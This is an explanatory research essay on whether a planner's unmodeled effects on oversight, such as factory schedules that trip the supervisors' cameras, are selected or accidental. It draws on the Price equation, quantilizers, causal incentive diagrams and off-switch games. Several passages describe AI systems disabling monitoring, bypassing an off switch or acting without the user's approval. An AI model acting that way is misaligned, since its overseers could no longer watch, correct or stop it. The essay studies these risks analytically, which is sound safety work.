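# Are a planner's unmodeled effects on oversight selected or accidental?

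## Planners, world models and what the models leave out

In artificial intelligence, a planner is a system that searches over possible plans and outputs the one with the best score. It computes the score before anyone carries out the plan, using a world model, which is a formal description of states, actions and consequences. Route finders, factory schedulers and many game-playing programs work this way. A planner usually has oversight, meaning the people who watch its work and can correct or stop it, together with their sensors and controls. A plan can damage this oversight even when the world model doesn't include it, and there are two opposed accounts of why this would happen.

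### How a planner picks a plan

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) uses the textbook planning model, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a function that gives the next state for each action in each state where the action is possible. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal state. In STRIPS, a standard notation for such problems, a state is a list of the propositions that are true in it ("the vase is whole", "the robot is at the door"). Each action has preconditions, a list of propositions it makes true and a list of propositions it makes false. Any proposition on neither list keeps its old value. Planning researchers call this the frame assumption, and it covers only the propositions that someone included in the vocabulary.

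Many planners grade plans as well as checking whether they reach a goal. For each candidate plan p, the world model predicts an outcome M(p), and the objective function U gives that outcome a value. The planner outputs the plan with the highest value of U(M(p)), which is called the plan's modeled score. There are too many long plans to check them all (ten choices at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ plans), so practical planners extend promising beginnings and drop the rest, still comparing plans using only the model's predictions.

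When someone executes the plan, the world produces an actual outcome, W(p), which scores U(W(p)) on the same measure. With a good model, U(W(p)) is close to U(M(p)), but W(p) contains far more than M(p). An unrepresented variable is a feature of the real world for which the model has no variable, so it has a value in W(p) but none in M(p). The model limits what the planner computes but not what the executed plan causes, since a motor heats the room whether or not the model has a variable for temperature.

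### Where world models come from, and why they have gaps

Engineers write some world models by hand. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a proposal for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point to controllers for airplanes and self-driving cars, where engineers know or control the operating environment. They doubt that anyone could write a sufficiently accurate model of human users or the world economy entirely by hand. The alternative for such settings is a fitted model, which a learning procedure estimates from records of actions and outcomes.

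The distinction between the two kinds has become less clear. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss having language models write probabilistic programs that human experts then audit, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a research program for models that agents learn from experience but that can still be formally analyzed. The distinction still matters here because the two kinds of model acquire their gaps differently.

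A hand-written model lacks a variable because its author did not include it, whereas a fitted model may lack one because the records never contained it or because the fitting procedure discarded it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how learned models lead to unsafe decisions, describes fitted models. MuZero, which plans by tree search, learns a model that predicts rewards, values and promising actions but never reconstructs the observations. The task and its rewards largely determine what such a model preserves. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable needed to choose between safe actions, and nothing in the fitting forces the model to distinguish them.

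More effort narrows these gaps but doesn't close them. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, hold that incompleteness is inevitable in any model, "handcrafted or machine acquired". They cite two old problems in describing actions. Nobody can list every condition an action needs to work as described (the qualification problem) or all of its indirect consequences (the ramification problem). Designers also sometimes leave details out of a model on purpose to make planning faster.

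A planner's world model is especially likely to leave out oversight, because oversight partly consists of people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behavior could be both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the model allow a whole set of possible behaviors for each person, and that the safety requirement be checked against every one of them. They don't require a world model to be complete, but it must cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. If the specification protected oversight, the model would have to represent the ways a plan could damage oversight. The dispute concerns planners whose models don't meet this requirement.

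### Missing from the objective, or missing from the model

In the best-known example of an unwanted effect, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. The robot will probably knock the vase over. Amodei, Olah and colleagues argue that an objective covering only one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the others.

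Suppose the robot's world model has a proposition for the vase. The planner then correctly predicts that the vase will break, but this doesn't affect its choice of plan, because the broken vase is in M(p) and U gives it no weight. This is omission from the objective, the problem that Klassen and colleagues set out to solve. In one of their test problems, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaves oil in every cell it touches, after which a beaver and a raccoon can no longer enter those cells. The model has propositions for the oil, but the goal mentions only the factory.

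Their remedy is to rewrite the planning problem. In the simplest version, once the plan has reached its goal, the planner must also tick off every proposition that the goal leaves out. Ticking off a changed proposition adds a penalty of 1 and ticking off an unchanged one adds nothing, so the plan with the lowest penalty is the one that changes least. Another version adds a penalty for each goal that the truck prevents an animal from reaching. On the wildlife problem, the ordinary plan blocked all three of the animals' listed goals. The plan from this second version blocked one, but planning time rose from 0.5 to 38 seconds.

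All of this depends on the model including the oil. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since their method needs a representation detailed enough to show, for instance, whether a vase is broken. They also observe that hand-designed planning problems often lack the symbols to represent many side effects.

Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that an agent's description of the world may include only the features relevant to its assigned task. A later paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), considers a robot that must push a box to a destination as fast as possible. The robot's model includes everything it needs to minimize the time, but not what happens to a rug when a box slides over it. The fastest route crosses the rug, so the robot dirties it. The paper's formalism puts the probability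 of such an effect in a separate function, which takes the robot's trajectory and the real environment as inputs. The robot may have no access to this function.

This is omission from the model. The model doesn't predict dirt, so a designer who wanted to add "keep the rug clean" to the objective would have no variable to express it with. There are indirect ways around the gap. In the experiments, the robot's state records which type of surface the box is on, so a person can supply penalties (10 for a severe effect, 5 for a mild one) and the robot can learn to attach them to surface types, still without a variable for dirt. The same researchers also study having a person alter the surroundings, which here could mean rolling up the rug. Both remedies require a person who has noticed the problem, or at least some signal from outside the original model.

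A model may also include a variable but predict it wrongly, which is easy to mistake for leaving the variable out. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) lists six situations that can lead people to write incomplete goals. It has separate entries for a model with no vocabulary for the side effect and a model that has the vocabulary but whose dynamics show the effect as impossible. When the dynamics are wrong, even an explicit instruction to avoid the effect can fail, because the planner will find plans that comply in the model but cause the effect in reality.

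Deliberately simplifying a model can cause the same problem. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) counts a state as a side effect of simplifying when the state can actually result from the action, a human has marked it as risky to stop and replan in, and the reduced model omits it from the action's possible outcomes. The reduced model can still represent the state, and a more detailed description of the action would restore it as an outcome.

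Planners can hedge against errors of this kind. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) treats some preconditions and effects of actions as merely possible. Including or excluding each of k such entries gives up to 2ᵏ complete models, and the method traces a plan through all of them. However, these models all use the same fixed set of propositions, so the method does not hedge against the omission of a proposition from that set. As Wang and colleagues put it, a planner can therefore report no constraint violations and still be unsafe if its model omits the relevant event.

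The dispute over oversight is about variables missing from the planner's model. If the model predicted that a plan would keep supervisors from seeing what the planner was doing, and the objective gave that no weight, the explanation would simply be that the designers forgot to penalize it. The harder case is a planner that computes nothing about its supervisors.

### A factory with cameras

For example, a planner might schedule a factory's machines to maximize the number of units finished per day. Each plan is a schedule for one day that specifies which machine runs which job, when, and how fast. The world model covers the jobs and the machines' speeds and power draw. It predicts the day's output for each candidate schedule, and the planner returns the schedule with the highest predicted output.

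Supervisors watch the floor through cameras and stop any run that looks unsafe. The world model has no variables for the cameras or the supervisors, so the modeled score can differ from the real result for reasons that the model cannot represent. If the model predicts 500 units for a schedule and a supervisor halts a run that would have made 20 of them, the real result is 480.

The cameras share a circuit with the machines. When the machines draw a lot of power, they can trip the camera supply, and the screens go dark while the machines keep running. The model represents power draw but not the wiring or the cameras, just as the box-pushing robot's model represents the type of surface but not dirt. An engineer who knew about the wiring could cap the power draw or move the cameras to another circuit without changing what the model represents, but in this example nobody has done either.

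Engineers might write the model from the machines' data sheets or fit it to the factory's production records. Supervisors were watching the floor when those records were made and sometimes stopped a run, but the records have no column for the cameras, so the fitted model has no camera variable.

The planner outputs a schedule, the operators run it, and the camera supply trips. By the definition that Klassen, McIlraith and Muise use, the trip is a side effect, because executing the plan caused a change in the real world that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. This definition leaves open whether the trip was chance, or whether schedules that trip the cameras turn up more often among the planner's choices than among schedules at large.

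On one view, the dark screens are an accidental side effect, like the noise or the heat. The planner compared schedules by predicted output, and that comparison did not include the cameras, so the search did not optimize for their failure.

The other view is that these effects are selected. High-scoring plans differ systematically from plans in general, and some of those differences, such as heavy use of power or other resources, also tend to disable monitoring. A search for high scores will therefore favor plans that disable the cameras, even though no variable in the model represents them.

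## What it means for a plan's effect to be selected

Both views can be true of the same schedule, because "selected" has two senses. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober distinguished them for the traits of organisms in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. The distinction applies to plans with little change, since a planner's search also ranks a large population, and the top-ranked plan comes with all of its traits.

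### Selection of a trait and selection for a trait

Sober illustrated the distinction with a children's toy. *From Toys to Games*, a critique of the idea that natural selection works like a filter, describes the toy as holding balls of different sizes and colors, with four platforms whose holes get narrower toward the base. If someone shakes the toy, only the smallest balls reach the bottom. Suppose the smallest balls are all green and none of the others are. Then only green balls reach the bottom, and the toy has sorted by color as reliably as by size. But color didn't determine which balls fell, because a small red ball would also have reached the bottom and a large green one would have stuck.

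Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, says there is selection of a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than individuals that lack it, and selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. The toy selects green balls and small balls, but it selects only for smallness. The same problem arises in organisms when traits are linked. For instance, when one gene influences several traits, a useless trait can spread along with a useful one.

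Sober wrote the 2008 paper against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who had argued that "selection for" requires either a mind that chooses or laws about which traits are fitter, and that nature has neither. Fodor discussed his own version of the toy, in which round red marbles and square marbles of other colors pass over a filter with round holes. He accepted that this filter selects for shape, because its construction lets only round marbles through. Sober replied that nature has such mechanisms too. The way a mechanism works can make it true that shape mattered and color didn't, even if no one intended it.

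A camera failure can therefore help a schedule get chosen even when the planner was not aiming for one.

A trait can also help its bearers and still fail to spread. Sober mentions in a footnote that correlations between traits influence whether a trait that selection favors gets selected. A coat color that hides an animal from predators might come with a weak heart, and the color would become rarer even though it helps. So evidence that an effect is useful doesn't show that it will be common among the selected plans.

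### Four cases in the factory

Sober's distinction gives four ways in which a schedule that the planner chose can end up disabling the cameras.

The failure is accidental if it is no more common among high-scoring schedules than among schedules in general. For example, one of the day's jobs might run on either of two presses, and the left press might shake a camera cable loose. The world model has the same speed and power figures for both presses, so for every schedule that uses the left press for this job, there is an otherwise identical schedule that uses the right press and gets the same score. Half of the schedules at every level of predicted output therefore cause the failure. The planner may well output one of them, but no more often than a random draw would.

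The shared circuit in the factory example is a case of selection by correlation, in which an effect is more common among chosen plans because it accompanies a high score without contributing to it. Schedules with high predicted output run the machines fast, and the extra power draw trips the cameras' power supply. The trip can't have raised the modeled score, because the planner computed that score before any machine started. If an engineer moved the cameras to their own circuit, the failures would stop and the planner would rank the schedules as before. In Sober's terms, there is selection of camera failure and selection for speed.

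An effect is selected by contribution when it is more common among chosen plans because it helps produce the outcomes by which plans, models or planners are ranked. The camera failure can be selected this way only if it can affect such a ranking. It cannot affect the score in a single search over a hand-written model that omits the cameras. But suppose the factory's managers try two settings of the planner for a month each and keep the one that makes more units. Both settings produce schedules with a predicted output of 500 units a day. Under the first, the cameras work, and a halted run reduces actual output to 480. Under the second, the camera supply trips early in the shift, nobody halts anything and the factory makes all 500. The managers therefore keep the second, even if they know nothing about the cameras. Moving the cameras to their own circuit would remove that setting's advantage.

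An intended effect is one that the planner represents and uses to raise its score. To intend an effect on oversight, the planner would need a different world model, with a variable for the cameras' power supply and a rule that supervisors halt a risky run if they can see it. It might then schedule a burst of heavy machine use just before a risky run because it predicts that the burst will darken the screens and save 20 units.

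One physical failure can fit more than one of these descriptions. The shared circuit produces selection by correlation in the planner's search. If the managers also compare settings by real output, the same circuit produces selection by contribution in their comparison. Whether an effect is selected therefore depends on which ranking we consider.

### Measuring selection with the Price equation

Biologists have a standard measure of selection, which George Price derived while reworking the mathematics of how altruism toward relatives evolves. It applies to anything that can be ranked and counted. Let Z be the amount of some effect that a plan has, and let w be the weight that selection gives the plan. For a planner that outputs a single plan, w is 1 for that plan and 0 for all the others. The average of Z among the selected plans then differs from its average among all candidates by

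shift in the average of Z = Cov(w, Z) / (mean of w).

The average of Z after selection is its weighted average, which equals the mean of wZ divided by the mean of w. Subtracting the ordinary mean of Z leaves the covariance of w and Z (the mean of wZ minus the product of the two means) divided by the mean of w. The full Price equation has a second term for traits that change between parent and offspring. That term is zero here because choosing a schedule doesn't change what it would do to the cameras.

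For example, a planner might choose among four schedules with predicted outputs of 440, 460, 480 and 500 units. Only the 500-unit schedule makes the cameras fail. Z is 1 if the cameras fail and 0 otherwise, so the average of Z is the failure rate, which is 0.25 before selection. The planner picks the 500-unit schedule, so w is 1 for that schedule and 0 for the others. The means of w and wZ are then both 0.25, and the covariance of w and Z is 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Dividing the covariance by the mean of w gives a shift of 0.75, which raises the failure rate from 25% to 100%.

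This calculation does not require the planner to represent Z. The predicted outputs determine w and the factory's wiring determines Z, so every schedule has both values, and their covariance exists whether or not anyone computes it. An engineer who had the list of schedules and knew the wiring could compute it. The planner could not, but its choice would still shift the failure rate, just as the toy sorts by color even though no part of it responds to color.

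The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the machines run fastest on a steady voltage, and a steady voltage also keeps the cameras on. High-scoring schedules would then keep the voltage steadier than the average schedule does, so the search would favor schedules that keep the cameras working. The sign depends on facts about the factory, such as which devices share a circuit.

Because the formula is plain arithmetic, it gives a nonzero shift for almost any single choice, including an accidental one. If the planner happens to output a schedule that uses the left press, the rate of loose cables rises from one half to one, and if it outputs a right-press schedule on another day, the rate falls to zero. Over many searches these shifts cancel. Calling an effect selected is a claim about the expected covariance over many searches, so a single dark screen is poor evidence for it.

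The Price equation also measures only selection of a trait. Sober compares the theory of natural selection to classical physics, where separate source laws describe gravitational and electrical forces, and a consequence law, F = ma, gives the effects of either one. The Price equation works like a consequence law. If correlation, contribution and intention produce the same covariance, they shift the failure rate by the same amount, and an engineer can't tell from the shift alone which of them was responsible.

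### The best of 10,000 schedules

The size of the shift depends on how strongly the effect correlates with the score and on how many plans the planner compares. A simple statistical model gives a rough estimate of this size.

Let S be a schedule's modeled score and Z the strain it puts on the camera supply, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. Assume that across candidate schedules they follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve) with correlation r. The cameras fail when Z exceeds 3, which happens with about 13 in every 10,000 schedules. The planner draws 10,000 schedules and outputs the one with the highest modeled score, which on average lies 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. If schedules have an average predicted output of 400 units with a standard deviation of 26, the winner's predicted output averages about 500 units.

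Among schedules with a given score s, the strain Z is again normal, with mean rs and variance 1 − r². The chance of camera failure is therefore

P(Z > 3 given S = s) = 1 − Φ((3 − rs) / √(1 − r²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With r = 0.3 and s = 3.85, the chosen schedule's strain has a mean of 1.16 and a standard deviation of 0.95. The failure threshold is then 1.93 standard deviations away, where it had been 3, and the chance of crossing it is 2.7%. The top score varies a little from one search to the next, which makes almost no difference here but raises the figure for r = 0.7 from 33.5% to about 34%.

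| Correlation r between score and strain | Average strain of the chosen schedule | Chance that the cameras fail | Compared with a random schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.13% | the same |
| 0.3 | 1.16 | 2.7% | 20 times as likely |
| 0.7 | 2.70 | 34% | 250 times as likely |
| −0.3 | −1.16 | under 0.001% | less than a hundredth as likely |

The average strain in the table is the shift from the Price equation, and under the normal assumption it is simply r times 3.85.

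About 13 in every 10,000 schedules trip the cameras, and with r = 0.7 the planner outputs one of them about a third of the time. The row for r = 0.3 gives some support to both sides of the dispute. A correlation of 0.3 is weak (the score accounts for only 9% of the variance in strain), but it makes the failure 20 times as likely. Still, more than 97% of the chosen schedules leave the cameras running, so a search can systematically favor an effect without producing it often.

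Longer searches increase the effect of any correlation. With r = 0.3, the failure rate is about 1% if the planner compares 100 schedules and about 5% if it compares a million. With r = 0.7, comparing a million schedules raises the rate to about 71%. With r = 0, the rate stays at 0.13% however many schedules the planner compares. With a negative r, more search makes the cameras less likely to fail.

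### What the normal assumption hides

These figures use a single number, r, for the relationship between score and strain across all schedules, from ordinary ones to the best one in 10,000. In a real factory, the relationship may be different among the highest-scoring schedules.

Suppose that strain is unrelated to score until S reaches 3, and that schedules scoring above 3 need the machines' overdrive mode, which always trips the cameras. No other schedule trips them. Let Z equal S whenever S is above 3, and otherwise let Z be an independent draw from the part of the bell curve below 3. Score and strain each still follow a standard normal distribution, and the base rate of failure is still 0.13%. The correlation across all schedules is now about 0.015, which an engineer studying a few hundred ordinary schedules would almost certainly miss. Applying the formula above to this correlation gives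 a failure rate of 0.16%, but the actual rate is practically 100%, because the best of 10,000 schedules nearly always scores above 3.

The error can also go the other way. Strain might rise with score across ordinary schedules, while the very fastest schedules switch on a device that evens out the power draw. The correlation across all schedules would then be high, but the planner's choice would almost never trip the cameras.

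The same difficulty arises in research on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that whether the law holds depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, optimizing the measure can damage the goal. *Another view of quantilizers* gives the informal example of a paperclip factory. The factory's output tends to go up with its usefulness to the owner, but a factory that makes an extremely high number of paperclips is probably quite bad for them.

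These works are about how a score relates to what people want, whereas the cameras are an effect that the score doesn't include. But the problem with estimating r is the same. A correlation measured over everyday schedules, whether large or close to zero, is weak evidence about the schedules that a long search outputs.

### A limit that holds for any distribution

A planner can limit the shift without knowing anything about the tails, but it has to give up choosing the best plan. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called such a system a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over possible actions, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top few percent.

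Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the exact rule. For a chosen fraction q, each action above the cutoff gets its base probability divided by q, and each action below it gets zero. An action exactly on the cutoff gets the remaining probability. So no action is more than 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution.

The same limit holds for any set of actions, including all the schedules that trip the cameras. If these schedules make up a fraction b of the base distribution, they can make up at most b/q of the top fraction q, even if every one of them lands there. For a base rate of 0.13%, picking at random from the top 10% of schedules gives a failure rate of at most about 1.3%, and picking from the top 1% gives at most about 13%. The actual rate can be well below the limit. With a normal distribution and r = 0.7, picking from the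 top 1% gives a failure rate between 6% and 7%. MIRI states the result in terms of expected cost, which for a quantilizer that uses the top 10% is at most 10 times the expected cost of acting on the base distribution, and for the top 1% at most 100 times.

Once q is as small as the base rate, the limit reaches 100% and no longer rules anything out. A planner that takes the best of 10,000 schedules is far past this point, which is why the overdrive example was possible. The limit also depends on the base distribution. If 40% of ordinary schedules trip the cameras, choosing from the top 10% could trip them every time. MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and repetition is also a problem for the factory because it needs a new schedule every day. If the chance of a camera failure is 1.3% each day and the days are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 250 working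 days is about 96%.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the system optimized a stand-in for the intended goal. In a pinball game, for instance, a system could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the hypothetical designer did not want. The base distribution came from recordings of people playing. On all three tasks, ordinary optimizers scored well on the stand-in but badly on the real goal, and quantilizers did better on the real goal. A quantilizer that used the top 1% clearly outperformed plain imitation of the human players in a hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those was pinball, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

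These tasks involved a flawed objective rather than a gap in a world model, so they are only indirect evidence about the cameras. Carey points out a closer case. Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at the same method in 2017 for planning with a learned world model, using the model's predicted performance as the score.

### Incentive or accidental side effect

Some of the disagreement about unmodeled effects is over words. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study AI systems whose behavior can change what their users want. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive to influence the user if every optimal policy (rule for choosing actions) for that objective makes the user's preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing.

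An appendix compares this definition with an older one, the instrumental control incentive, which exists only if the optimal decision gains utility by influencing the variable in question. Carroll and colleagues separate the two with an objective that rewards only entropy, the randomness of the policy's actions. The best policy acts completely at random, and user preferences play no part in the objective or in the choice of policy. But in a particular environment, acting at random may go together with certain changes in what users want. For instance, a recommender that showed items at random might give its users interests they would not have developed by themselves. Optimizing successfully for entropy would then also change users' preferences.

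Under the older definition, this objective gives no incentive to influence users, and most researchers would call the change an accidental side effect. Carroll and colleagues count it as an incentive, though they grant that the agent isn't "intentionally" trying to bring about the change. They use the broader definition for a practical reason. Earlier proposals try to keep agents unaware of how they can influence people, assuming that accidental side effects are generally less harmful than direct attempts at influence. Carroll and colleagues doubt this holds in many real settings, and cite a simulated recommender system from the earlier research as a counterexample.

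Another of their examples is closer to the camera case. Derek wants above all to be a poet, and his AI assistant maximizes his satisfaction as judged by his original preferences, so its best policy is to encourage him. Once he lives as a poet, he comes to dislike it. The assistant's objective assigns no value to his change of mind, but the change comes with the life that scores best by his original preferences.

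In the terms of the four cases, Derek's change of mind is selected by correlation, and so is the change in the users' preferences if it is more common under highly random policies than under policies in general. This condition matters because Carroll and colleagues' definition compares effects with inaction, while the Price equation compares them with the average candidate. Suppose every possible schedule heats the factory floor by the same amount. If we extend Carroll and colleagues' definition from preferences to physical effects, the heat counts as an incentive, because every optimal schedule leaves the floor warmer than an idle factory would. Under the Price equation the heat isn't selected, because it doesn't vary between schedules. The loose camera cable is accidental on both measures, because for every optimal schedule that uses the left press, there is an equally good one that uses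 the right.

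## The argument that effects outside the model are accidental

The argument that the dark screens are an accident starts from what the planner computes. It has six steps:

1. The planner ranks plans by modeled score alone.
2. The modeled score depends only on variables that the world model represents.
3. So two plans that differ only in an unrepresented effect get equal scores.
4. So the planner never chooses a plan for the sake of such an effect.
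5. Oversight withstands actions that are not aimed at it.
6. So harm to oversight is rare and undirected.

Steps 1 and 2 are true by definition of any planner that scores plans inside a world model, and steps 3 and 4 follow from them. Step 5 is about the cameras, the wiring and the supervisors, and no fact about the planner's search can establish it.

### What equal scores rule out

The factory's two presses illustrate step 3. A schedule that shakes the camera cable loose gets the same score as the otherwise identical schedule on the other press. The planner might break the tie by keeping whichever schedule it found first, but it can't use the state of the cable to do so.

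*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes building incentives into personal AI agents and measuring whether they work. It uses a term from economics, "zero elasticity", for an incentive that doesn't enter an agent's decision problem, because the agent's behavior doesn't respond to it. For example, the factory planner would output the same schedules if a dark screen saved 200 units a day instead of 20.

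So the planner doesn't intend the camera failures, and within a single search they can't improve a schedule's rank. In the conclusion, "undirected" means that the planner wouldn't look for a way around a repair. Suppose an engineer moved the cameras to their own circuit. A planner with no camera variable would keep its old schedules, and the repair would hold. If the planner were instead using blackouts as a means to more output, it would search for another way to darken the screens, and might start using the left press to shake the cable loose.

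However, equal scores do not rule out selection by correlation. Suppose that 100 of the planner's 10,000 candidate schedules are fast and tie for the top score. Of the other 9,900, 1% trip the cameras. Of the fast ones, 40 do, and only wiring details missing from the model keep the other 60 from doing so. Each fast schedule that trips the cameras therefore ties with 60 that don't, and steps 1 to 4 all hold. The planner picks one of the 100 without regard to the cameras, yet it still has a 40% chance of tripping them, compared with 1.39% for a schedule drawn at random from all 10,000.

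Step 3 is about schedules that are alike in everything the model represents. But the planner mostly compares schedules that differ in speed, and step 3 doesn't show how those differ in their effect on the cameras.

### A formal test for using a variable as a means

Researchers at DeepMind and the universities of Oxford and Toronto have turned the idea behind step 4 into a theorem. They draw a decision problem as a causal influence diagram, a graph with one node for the decision, one or more for utility and one for each other variable. Arrows show which variables directly affect which. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define an instrumental control incentive on a variable X as present if, for every optimal policy,

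E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o].

Here U is the total utility, o is the information available when the agent decides, d is some alternative decision, and X_d is the value X would have had under d. U(X_d) is the utility when X takes that value while everything else responds to the agent's actual decision. If replacing X with X_d changes the expected utility, some of the decision's value comes through X.

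To apply the test, suppose the factory planner has the larger model it would need to intend a blackout, in which supervisors halt any risky run they can see. In this example, only schedules that darken the screens reach 500 units, so the optimal schedule scores 500. If the machines stay on that schedule but the cameras are set as they would be under a gentler one, which leaves them on, the supervisors halt the run and output falls to 480. Because the score changes, the planner has an instrumental control incentive on the cameras. In the original model, the score stays at 500 when the cameras change, so there is no incentive.

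Everitt and colleagues also prove a criterion that needs only the diagram. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one way of filling in the numbers produces the incentive. The criterion can therefore rule out an incentive when the path is missing, but it can't confirm that one exists or rank incentives by strength.

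Both halves of the path are necessary. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, criticize an older definition of incentives that counted every variable an agent would benefit from controlling. Under that definition, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

For the factory planner, the path runs from the schedule through power draw to the cameras, but no arrow leads from the cameras to the modeled score. This proves step 4 if the utility node is the modeled score. In the actual factory, working cameras can affect output because they let supervisors halt runs, which reduces output. If the utility node is actual output instead, the path is complete and the criterion no longer rules out an incentive.

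The right diagram depends on the question. Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), evaluates an agent's intent in a model of the agent's beliefs, even where these differ from reality. By that standard, the factory planner does not intend to darken the screens. But Carey also gives an example, credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which redrawing the diagram removes the incentive. A Q-learner is a program that learns from experience how much reward to expect after each action in each situation, then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole program as an agent pursuing reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. If we model only the part that picks the highest estimate, the future state is no longer a means to anything, and the program's influence on it becomes a side effect.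 The program behaves identically in both cases, and Carey warns that any harmful influence may still be finely tuned to its objective.

The factory planner with a hand-written model doesn't have this problem, because its output figures come from data sheets. A planner that estimates those figures from actual production might have it, since past camera failures could have affected the estimates.

### When the off switch is in the model

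Steps 1 to 4 imply that an incentive to disable oversight can appear once the model includes the oversight, and game-theoretic work on shutdown shows when it does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines the claim that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to preserve itself. In the game, a robot can take an action that is worth V to a human, but is uncertain about V. It can act immediately and bypass the off switch, propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot's model includes the human, the off switch and the option of disabling the switch.

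Whether the robot disables the switch depends on how its model represents the human. Suppose the model treats the human as random, letting the robot proceed with probability p whatever the action is worth. Waiting is then worth p times the expected value of V, which never exceeds the value of the better of the other two options. If the expected value of V is 20 and p is 0.9, waiting is worth 18, so the robot bypasses the switch for an expected value of 20.

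Now suppose that the human knows V and lets the robot proceed only if V is positive. If V is equally likely to be +60 or −20, acting immediately is still worth 20 on average. Waiting is worth 30, because the human blocks the bad case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

min{E[V | V > 0] · P(V > 0), E[−V | V < 0] · P(V < 0)},

which is the smaller of 30 and 10 in this example. The advantage can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain of V has nothing to learn from the human. For such a robot, waiting is optimal only if the human always decides correctly.

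The factory planner with the larger model resembles the robot that treats the human's decisions as chance events. Its objective is fixed, and under its rule supervisors halt every risky run they see, so a halt counts as a loss of 20 units but gives no evidence that the run was a bad idea. Adding the cameras to the model without making the planner uncertain about its objective would create an incentive that the planner doesn't have with the smaller model. This is a reason to leave oversight out of a planner's model on purpose.

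Even uncertainty about the objective and a rational human may not be enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), drop the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In their main example, an AI assistant writes code to delete some files for a user. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, which only the user knows, and the code suits only one of the two, which only the assistant knows. All four combinations are equally likely, and both parties want the same payoff if the code runs:

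| Operating system | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user's best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0, the average rises to 1.75, the highest that any pair of policies can achieve. So an assistant whose goals exactly match its user's still bypasses the user half the time. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait for the user without lowering the payoff if it has no useful information that the user lacks. When it does have such information, however, telling the user more can make the assistant wait less often.

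*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) describes a similar gap in knowledge at a company. A coding agent proposes to rewrite a login module and finds a hidden flaw that the rewrite would expose. The chief executive who must approve the change can't inspect the code.

In all of these games the agent represents the human who can stop it. Thornley (2024) writes in *The shutdown problem* that the game-playing program MuZero doesn't know that people could shut it down and can't prevent them from doing so. He contrasts it with an imagined agent called Robot, which knows that people could shut it down and is able to interfere. Thornley's theorems about when agents try to prevent shutdown use the agent's own probability that someone will press the shutdown button after each available action. A planner with no variable for the button has no such probabilities,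 so the theorems don't apply to it.

But Thornley gives two reasons for MuZero's safety, and only one applies to the factory planner. Neither system represents the people who can stop it. However, the planner can disable those people's equipment, because its schedules draw power from the same circuit, whereas MuZero can only make moves in a game. The off-switch results explain why the planner won't do this deliberately, but they give no estimate of how often it will happen anyway.

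### Side effects that every optimal plan shares

Everitt and colleagues point out that an instrumental control incentive leaves out side effects, even when all optimal policies affect a variable in the same way. Carey's thesis adds a broader concept to cover these. There is an impact incentive on a variable W, relative to a baseline policy π′, if every optimal policy π satisfies

δ(W(π, ε), W(π′, ε)) > c

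for some setting ε of the model's random inputs. W(π, ε) is the value that W takes under policy π with those inputs, δ measures the distance between two values, and c is a threshold. In words, optimal behavior always moves W away from where the baseline would have left it, whether or not this helps the agent.

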